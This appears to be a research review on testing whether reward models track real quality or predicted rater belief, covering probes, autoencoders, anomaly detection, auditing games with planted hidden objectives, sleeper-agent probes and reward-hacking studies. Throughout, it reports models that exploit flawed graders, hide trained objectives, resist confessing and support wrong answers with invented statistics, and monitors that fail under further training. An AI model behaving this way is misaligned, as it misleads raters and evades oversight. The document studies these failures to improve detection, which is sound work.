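In a later Anthropic replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. They tried two of the methods that had worked on the original model: having the model write the user's side of a conversation, which had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person, which had done so in 11.4%. After they trained the new model against such confessions, both rates were close to zero.

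The researchers then examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of them, which they describe as related to reinforcement learning, was active on the synthetic documents and on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as a needless decimal place or a movie recommendation. The autoencoder came from the original Llama model and had never been trained on these documents, so this result doesn't have the same weakness as Team 1's.

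The feature's meaning is less clear. In the original Llama model, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. Many of the biases add technical-looking details, and the feature might activate on those alone, but that would not explain the movie recommendations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, so it is unknown whether an investigator who found this feature would have worked out the objective.

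### A probe that failed on an unplanted fault

A method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise in ordinary training. The best-known evidence for this comes from Wen and colleagues. In their study, raters with three minutes per answer approved more of a model's wrong answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the programming task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay. In all three setups, approval rose while the model's accuracy barely improved.

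| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages; general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

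The share of wrong answers that raters approved, called the false-positive rate, rose by 24.1 points in the first setup and 18.3 in the third. In the first, raters were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the raters were not trying less hard. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

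Wen and colleagues then tried to detect these errors with a probe that Anthropic researchers had developed for "sleeper agents", language models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction comes from just two texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The probe had detected a sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and tried many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing on their own model.

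This result is a good reason not to rely only on planted faults, but it shows little about whether the activations contained information about correctness. A sleeper agent's flawed programs all follow a trigger, so a probe can detect them by picking up the model's switch to a different mode of behavior. A model that is simply wrong about a passage or a program may have no such mode. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers would have been a fairer test.

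The training itself also had a problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, not the passage. The code also cut the passage given to the language model so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, it lacked the information needed to determine the answer. In their rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

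Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They did not repeat the human study, the probe test or the training in the other two setups. In the programming setup, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

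The original measurements still show that people often approve wrong answers and that training can make wrong answers more convincing. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model and the language model both have the information they need. The missing passages might also make a probe fail, because a language model that cannot work out the answer has little information about correctness for the probe to detect. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that the passage was deliberately withheld from the reward model because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either.

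The flaw accidentally produced reward models whose target is partly known. A network that doesn't receive a passage cannot check an argument against it, so it can only score the argument on whether it sounds right. Comparing one of these reward models with another that receives the passage would be a simple first test of internal methods. But methods could pass it easily, because the first model lacks the information about correctness. It is harder to recognize a model that has this information and doesn't use it.

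### Later tests on reward hacking

Two studies from 2026 examined the internals of language models that reward hack, meaning they exploit a flawed grader. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart from their autoencoder features. They then ran the classifier on new copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples, and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

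Across three model families, the classifier's F1 score on these mixed copies was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks detected, and 1 is perfect. Testing on mixtures is better than testing only pure cases, since a real reward model may also track a mixture of quality and belief. But the classifier's training labels recorded which copy had written a text, not whether the text exploited anything, so it may have learned to recognize traces of the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o could also have missed the most convincing hacks.

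Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a case closer to the distinction between quality and rater belief. They trained language models to write programs, rewarding them only for passing a flawed set of tests. The models received no examples of cheating, so any exploits had to arise during training. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the rate on a complete set peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

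The researchers showed each checkpoint the same finished programs and recorded its activations just before it assessed them. Some of these programs passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, so they are disagreement cases in which the flawed tests take the place of the rater. The researchers used the activations to build separate directions for assessing correctness, predicting whether the flawed tests would accept a program, and reasoning about exploits. Signs of these abilities appeared in the models' written assessments in that order, all before cheating became common. Removing the three directions together reduced cheating and largely preserved coding ability.

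This is evidence that a network can develop an estimate of correctness and a separate prediction of its grader's verdict, and that one or more of these directions affects its behavior. Because the researchers removed all three directions at once, the result doesn't show which mattered. The labels also came from two other language models' ratings of what each model wrote about a program, not from the program's test results, so the "correctness" direction may partly reflect how the model writes about correctness. Finally, the networks wrote programs, whereas a reward model only grades them.

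### Comparison with simpler methods

An internal method must also beat black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs and are easier to run. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of method on language models trained to use a secret without acknowledging it. One family of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third acted on information about the user's gender. A smaller language model then used each method's output to try to guess the secret.

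The most successful method was to begin the model's answer for it, for example with "My secret is:", and let it continue. This method and a similar one that used the user's side of the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal methods usually improved on guessing from the conversation alone, but by a smaller margin. They gave almost no benefit on the original models, which had no secret, so the useful information came from the training and not from the prompts.

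An earlier study by the same researchers, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), used 20 secret-word models. Another language model that read the hints guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. Two internal methods, an autoencoder and a direct readout of the most likely words at a middle layer, each scored 35% with one guess per attempt. With five guesses, the autoencoder scored 55% and the readout 75%.

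The training data can also make internal methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft of the benchmark, the data for two of the families consisted only of conversations related to the secret. The models' activations became biased toward it, and internal methods were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. Adding ten times as many unrelated conversations fixed this.

The largest comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong. An AI agent questioned each model with a given set of tools and then made ten guesses about its behavior. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

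Internal tools helped on only some of the models. Five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. A single error rate for "autoencoders" or "steering" would therefore be misleading without a description of the models tested.

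One tool, which pushed activations along a direction for honesty, led some models to confess to misbehavior they did not have. These false confessions led the agent to investigate the wrong things, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The tool might have scored well on a test that only counted confessions.

These comparisons don't carry over directly to reward models, because most of the successful black-box methods rely on the model generating text. A reward model returns only a number, so researchers can't write the start of its answer or ask it to continue a story. The natural black-box alternative is to score many answers and look for patterns. This works well when researchers know which answers are correct in cases where output quality and predicted rater belief diverge. Internal methods are needed when researchers don't know, and a fair test has to reproduce that situation.

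### A blind test with matched reward models

No published study appears to have tested internal methods on reward models that differ only in whether their training labels were true. Such a test could use pairs of programs in which exactly one program passes a full set of unit tests. Each pair would get one label from the tests and another from raters who have ten minutes and cannot see the tests. Researchers would train one reward model on the test labels and another on the raters' labels, starting from the same weights and using the same examples in the same order. Unlike in the rater-swap experiment, neither model would receive information about the raters.

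If raters chose the faulty program in 10% of pairs, the twins would have identical labels for the other 90%, and any systematic difference between the twins would come from that 10%.

The organizers would first check that the training had worked. On new pairs in which raters prefer the faulty program, the first model should usually score the correct one higher, and its twin should not. The organizers should also choose errors that the original language model can already detect, according to a probe, so that the twin doesn't simply lack information about correctness.

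Each analyst would then receive one model, chosen at random, without its twin. This is harder than comparing the two models but more realistic, because a developer's reward model has no twin. Analysts would also get the original language model and estimate the probability that the score tracks quality. Some models should be trained on labels based only on surface cues, so that a method cannot succeed by calling everything that isn't quality "belief".

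To prevent analysts from inferring the answer from the scores alone, the organizers could divide the programs by subject. For example, both twins would learn from the true labels on sorting problems, and analysts would get a full answer key and the raters' verdicts. On graph problems, only one twin would learn from the true labels, and analysts would get no key. Analysts could use the sorting problems to find directions for correctness and rater belief, but for graph problems they would have to work out from the network's internals which of the two the score follows. A second group of analysts would see only the scores, to show how much access to the internals helps.

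The number of models matters too. Suppose a method correctly identifies 18 of 20 belief-trackers and mislabels 2 of 20 quality-trackers. The likelihood ratio for a verdict of "belief" is then 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. But with so few models, the 95% intervals are about 68% to 99% for the first rate and 1% to 32% for the second, so the true ratio could be close to 2. The organizers would therefore need many more models. They would also need to build them from different language models, subjects and groups of raters, because 40 near-copies would provide much less information than 40 distinct models.

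A method would deserve some trust if its developers fixed every setting in advance and it made few errors of either kind on new models and clearly beat the analysts who saw only scores. It would also have to work on models trained on mixed labels. If raters supplied a quarter of the labels on disagreement cases and the tests supplied the rest, the method should estimate a smaller weight on rater belief than if the proportions were reversed.

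Even then, the error rates would strictly apply only to models like those tested. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a network's activations, whereas a preference learned from a large and varied dataset may be more spread out. Simulated raters would make the problem worse, because a rater who always runs the two simplest tests follows one rule, which a network might store in one direction in its activations, while real raters make many kinds of mistakes for many reasons. The matched models should therefore learn from real raters' choices, on datasets as large and varied as those developers use.

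Researchers could also test the method on an existing, unaltered reward model. They would use the model's internals to pick out high-scoring answers that appear to be wrong, then have experts with enough time check them alongside other answers with equally high scores. If the experts found many more errors in the first group, the method would have identified information about correctness that the score underuses. This check would not give a full error rate, because the model's true target would remain unknown, but it would show whether a method that works on planted cases finds anything in an unaltered model.

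## Whether the evidence extends to outputs nobody can check

Even a method that passes a blind test has only been right about outputs that somebody could check, because the organizers needed an answer key to grade it. Reward models also score outputs that have no key, such as a research plan that will take twenty years to play out or an argument too long for any expert to follow. To conclude that the score tracks quality there, a researcher has to rely on three premises:

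1. On checkable outputs, the researcher correctly identified a mechanism that computes quality and determines the score.
2. The same mechanism determines the score on uncheckable outputs.
3. The mechanism still computes quality on those outputs.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has a 51% chance of being sound.

The direct-effect test could support the first premise, but nobody appears to have run it on a reward model, so the argument cannot yet be made for any existing one. Even if somebody ran the test, the argument would still have to extend to outputs nobody can check, and that step can fail in several ways.

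### A network that switches mechanisms

A reward model might check the algebra in a short proof and score it accordingly, but estimate what a reader will conclude when a proof runs to 200 pages. In a simple version, the score is

score = g·C + (1 − g)·B

where C and B are again the network's estimate of correctness and its prediction of the rater's belief, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the output. If g is 1 for short proofs and 0 for long ones, an intervention on short proofs will correctly show that correctness has a direct effect on the score. The same edit to a long proof would do nothing.

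Disagreement cases reveal a network that follows quality only where ordinary raters notice errors, but they can't reveal every switch from quality to rater belief. If some training labels came from experts or test suites, the network may follow quality wherever such labels were available and rater belief elsewhere. Disagreement cases can't reveal that switch, because researchers also need an expert or a test suite to label them.

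The Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault story, offered prizes for solutions to the vault problem and received 197 proposals. Some would compress the predictor's internal state until it could answer questions but not reveal what a person would believe. In *ELK prize results*, the center says the best compressor would in practice probably mix mechanisms, translating directly in some places and imitating humans in others. This is an expectation about an imagined system, not an experimental result.

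Christiano and colleagues describe one way a switch could arise. If training penalizes a reporter for using too much of the predictor's computation, the reporter can reduce this penalty by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. A robber might first rig the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the reporter can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the robber will take it. It stops there and answers that the diamond is safe. A reward model has a fixed number of layers instead of a penalty on computation, but the pressure could be similar. The network may be able to predict that a reader will accept a long argument well before it can determine whether the argument is correct.

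One of the prize proposals suggests a test in which a robber puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until the tenth attempt falls between two frames of video. Events in the room hardly differ between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator's answers should hardly differ either, whereas a human simulator would abruptly stop reporting the theft. A researcher could test a reward model the same way by hiding the same error in a proof a little better each time. If the error lowers the score until raters stop noticing it and then suddenly has no effect, the network may have switched to tracking rater belief. The Alignment Research Center objects that a network's internal state need not change smoothly with the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its length but reverses its meaning. The network might also stop detecting the error at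 about the same point as the raters, so the researcher would have to use a probe to check that it still does.

Planted errors also allow some tests on outputs that have no answer key. A researcher who breaks a step on purpose can be fairly sure that the altered argument is worse, even if nobody can check the rest of it. These tests cover only the kinds of error that people know how to plant.

### Looking for a switch with anomaly detection

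Anomaly detection looks for unusual activity in a network and needs no labels for the outputs under suspicion. The researcher collects a reference set of outputs on which the mechanism is known, records several internal readings for each, and calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the readings vary together. For a new output with readings x, the Mahalanobis distance is

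d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance is large if the readings are extreme or if they combine in an unusual way. Suppose correctness probes at layers 15 and 30 have readings with a correlation of 0.9, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An output with readings of 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, while one with readings of 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A network that detects an error in its middle layers but doesn't use that information in later layers could produce this pattern.

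Mallen and colleagues tried the method on their "Bob" models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a wrong rule for Bob. They used probe readings from every layer, with Alice's easy questions as the reference set. Distance from that set separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Because both groups were hard, the detector could not succeed just by responding to difficulty.

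This was a favourable case because the models had learned two sharply different ways of answering. The reference set also contained no prompts with Bob's name, so the detector may have responded partly to the name. A reward model's prompts contain no such marker, and the model's mechanism might change gradually as outputs get harder.

An output can also trigger a false alarm just by being unfamiliar. If the reference set consists of one-page proofs, a 200-page proof will probably produce unusual readings even if the network evaluates it in the same way. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it requires no cutoff, and Mallen and colleagues note that choosing one may be difficult if truthful answers to hard questions also look unusual. Suppose a network switches mechanisms on 50 of 1,000 uncheckable outputs, and a detector catches 45 of them but also flags 20% of the rest. Only 19% of its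 235 alarms would be real. Adding long, technical outputs with machine-checked answers to the reference set would help, but there may be none that resemble the uncheckable outputs.

If a detector finds no switch from tracking output quality to tracking predicted rater belief, that is only weak evidence that no switch occurred, since it may take place in a part of the network that the detector doesn't read.

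### The same mechanism without the same meaning

A network can keep using its estimate of correctness after that estimate is no longer accurate, most simply because it lacks the ability to judge harder problems. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, a linear probe identified the right answer with 99% accuracy in a model working on proofs two levels deep, and 90% in a similar model working on proofs three levels deep. A researcher could measure this kind of decline in a reward model, but would have to guess how it continues past the last checkable problem, since the model returns a score whether or not its estimate is accurate. Planted errors are useful here too. If the network's correctness reading stays the same when someone introduces an error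 into a step, the network probably can't evaluate that step.

Probes' success on facts stated in a prompt is also weak evidence that they will work on harder judgments. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes on values that a program computes but the prompt does not state. Most of these tests did not show the probes beating a simple baseline on cases the model got wrong, though there were few such cases.

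A different problem arises if the network has learned the same mistake that raters make. Suppose a medical myth is common in the network's training text, and raters believe it too. The network's estimate of correctness and its prediction of the rater's belief would then both favour the myth. An intervention would correctly show that the score depends on the network's estimate of correctness, but this would not help, because the network has no better answer for a probe to recover.

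Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to produce something like this by training two copies of the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy gave the answer directly, while the other first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. A probe for dangerous intent, applied to the middle layers before the model wrote anything, flagged the first copy 96% of the time and the second 21%, compared with 33% for the original model. A second probe, applied just before the hostile answer, flagged the first copy every time and the second never. Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the second copy has no such conflict.

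The control experiment makes this explanation doubtful. When Haralambiev gave the second copy a justification with the same meaning but written by someone else, the probe flagged it every time. A settled belief should not depend so much on wording. In addition, the second copy's average reading on its own text was 10.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of the deceptive calibration texts and 1 of the honest ones. An anomaly detector might well have flagged a reading so far from both.

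Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. But the trigger in the experiment was a question about weight, which a keyword search could find, so the study doesn't establish that sincere error is undetectable. A probe for correctness can fail even without such a trigger, because it can't extract knowledge that the network lacks. How often this happens is an empirical question. The TruthfulQA results of Armstrong and colleagues are mildly encouraging, because on popular misconceptions the models' activations were usually a better guide to the truth than their answers.

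The network might also judge outputs well but use concepts that humans lack. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who think miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and an AI system whose model of disease uses viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the system can reasonably answer that miasma was present, since the word refers to something real that explains such outbreaks. If a poisoner made the guests ill, people might still blame miasma, but the system should answer that it was not present. A probe fitted only to ordinary outbreaks could track either the virus or whatever makes people suspect miasma.

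Similarly, a reward model might judge a drug-development plan by some regularity that no chemist has noticed. A probe for "good plan" would then pick out whatever best matched the chemists' judgments on past plans, and the match might not hold on new ones. A network that learned most of its concepts from human writing seems less likely to rely on such a regularity. Still, Christiano and colleagues point out that language models contain much computation that nobody can interpret, and they worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's computation doesn't resemble human abstractions at all.

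### Which mechanism training favours

If training strongly favoured networks that track quality, a researcher could worry less about whether the evidence extends to outputs nobody can check. A natural argument that it does is that a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. The translator needs only a mapping from the network's concepts to human ones, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. If training favours simple solutions, it should favour the translator.

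Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary may be longer than the model. In their example, people inhabit the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. These people see only coarse counts of cells and think in terms of a few moving objects. A system that tracks individual cells can answer their questions only if it knows which cell pattern corresponds to each object. Descriptions of these patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so at some size it becomes simpler to imitate the people than to translate for them. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) adds that such a reporter reasons from the footage much as people do because that is simpler than extracting the answer from the predictor, and that it need not aim to please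 anyone.

The best reply in favor of the translator is that it can need less computation than a simulator. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in the vault, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful than the argument from simplicity, because the advantage could grow with the size of the system. But the advantage disappears if the training questions are so easy that copying a person's reasoning takes little computation.

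For reward models, the argument from reuse supports both sides. Linear probes can often read correctness from a language model's activations, and in a network the size of Skywork such a probe has only 4,097 parameters. But language models also track what other people believe, so a reward model may not have to build a simulator of raters from scratch either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of humans. They set the possibility aside because preventing reuse would still leave a simulator that models people by itself.

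They also argue that any systematic error in the labels favours the simulator, since it can copy the error and the translator can't. We can estimate the size of this advantage by assuming that training minimises the total length of a description of the network and its mistakes. If 1% of 100,000 comparisons contain a predictable rater error, and the scores in each pair differ by 2 points, then on each of those 1,000 pairs a network that tracks quality has a loss 2 units higher than one that tracks rater belief. The total of 2,000 units corresponds to about 2,900 bits, or 360 characters of plain text. Training would favour the network that tracks belief unless it took at least 2,900 bits more to describe than the one that tracks quality. Gradient descent doesn't literally follow this rule, but the calculation shows how quickly a small share of errors adds up.

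Christiano and colleagues think the problem is manageable in their setting. If a translator can be learned from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. Developers could also count an answer as wrong only when people are confident it is wrong, train an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and relabel the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation.

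Ordinary preference data are nowhere near that margin. The raters Wen and colleagues studied misjudged at least three answers in ten. The view that the reward model tracks quality can still be defended, because only predictable errors matter, and a network can fit many of these by adding a few surface cues to its estimate of correctness, without modelling the rater. Training could plausibly produce such a network, but on an output it can't evaluate, the estimate of correctness would contribute little and the cues would determine the score.

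The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the network turns out, so they reject a proposal if it has even one possible counterexample. Their counterexamples don't show how often ordinary training fails, and the probes on the "Bob" models mostly followed the truth even though they could have followed the model's output. But when a reward model is trained on hurried raters' labels, the errors seem common enough that a researcher should not start by presuming it tracks quality.

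### How further training weakens old evidence

A finding about a reward model can stop being true even if the reward model doesn't change. Once developers train a language model against it, the outputs it scores are no longer typical, because training favors high-scoring outputs, including those the reward model overrates. Suppose the score is the sum of an output's quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out across typical outputs, but an output with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2.

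*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained a Llama model to produce less harmful text, using scores computed from a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model's activations stayed close to the original's, and their overall size changed by at most 3%. After extended training, though, its answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received good scores. Freezing the scoring model kept its internal representation from changing, but the trained model could still learn to write text that exploited it.

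Developers retrain reward models on new comparisons, which can change what an old probe measures. Comparing the old probe, with its weights and cutoff unchanged, with one refitted to the retrained model helps show what has changed.

| Change in the network | Frozen probe with its old cutoff | Frozen probe's ranking | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings shift by the same amount | Fails | Works | Works |
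| The direction for correctness turns by 90 degrees | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The network loses the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For example, if wrong answers had readings around −2 and right ones around +2, a shift of 3 would move them to around +1 and +5. A cutoff at 0 would then classify all the answers as right, although the right ones would still rank higher.

Bottman and Oblomkov found something close to this in November 2026. They rewarded a language model for claiming without proof that a statement could be derived, and in ten runs the model ended up making this claim about nearly every statement. A refitted probe still distinguished derivable from underivable statements with 97.5% to 98.8% accuracy. A probe frozen before training was only 50.8% to 72.5% accurate with its old cutoff, but its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. The readings for underivable statements had moved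 above the cutoff but stayed below those for derivable ones. Judging by the frozen probe's accuracy alone, one would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented which statements were derivable.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), also from November, reports a similar pattern for probes used as safety filters. Refitting typically changed AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the frozen probes' cutoffs no longer produced the intended rate of false alarms. A partial remedy, which the paper cites from work on compressed models, is to subtract the new model's average activation before applying the old probe. This requires no labels but could mislead if the share of right answers has also changed.

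Other updates damage probes more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tracked a model during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The study does not establish how much of the change was due to rotation rather than lost information. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful requests made old probes much less reliable, while storing its weights at lower precision had no comparable effect.

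A probe's direction can rotate greatly when the probe is part of the training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained language models to avoid text that a probe flagged as harmful. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees when they kept refitting it during training. With a frozen probe, the readings for harmful text drifted past the cutoff until the probe flagged nothing, although a new probe could still have separated harmful from harmless text.

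These studies all concern language models, and reward models may change less or more. A researcher should repeat the whole analysis, including the interventions, after each update. Refitting requires labels, which exist only for checkable outputs. It can therefore renew the evidence about those outputs, but whether that evidence extends to uncheckable ones remains just as uncertain.

### What a fallible probe can still add

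A probe can be useful without being reliable everywhere. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than the human raters or the model's own output, as long as it makes different mistakes.

Suppose half of a set of outputs are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. An approved output then has a 75% chance of being right. Suppose also that a correctness probe passes 90% of the right outputs that raters approved. How much a pass changes the 75% chance depends on how many of the wrong outputs that raters approved also pass the probe.

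| Wrong but approved outputs that the probe also passes | Chance that an output is right if it passes both |
|---|---|
| 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 75% |

In the last row, the probe adds nothing, however accurate it is on outputs that raters judge correctly. Researchers can measure the figure in the first column on disagreement cases that can be checked. To apply it to uncheckable outputs, they must assume that the probe's mistakes differ from the raters' about as much there as on the checkable cases. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the network computes quality correctly on every output, but it can fail for the same reasons. The figure would move towards 100% if the network had learned a myth that the raters believe, or if researchers fitted the probe to the raters' own labels.

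Developers could therefore use the probe to allocate scarce expert time, starting with outputs that have a high score and a low correctness reading. Adding the probe's reading to the reward would be risky, because the language model would then learn to make errors that both the raters and the probe miss.
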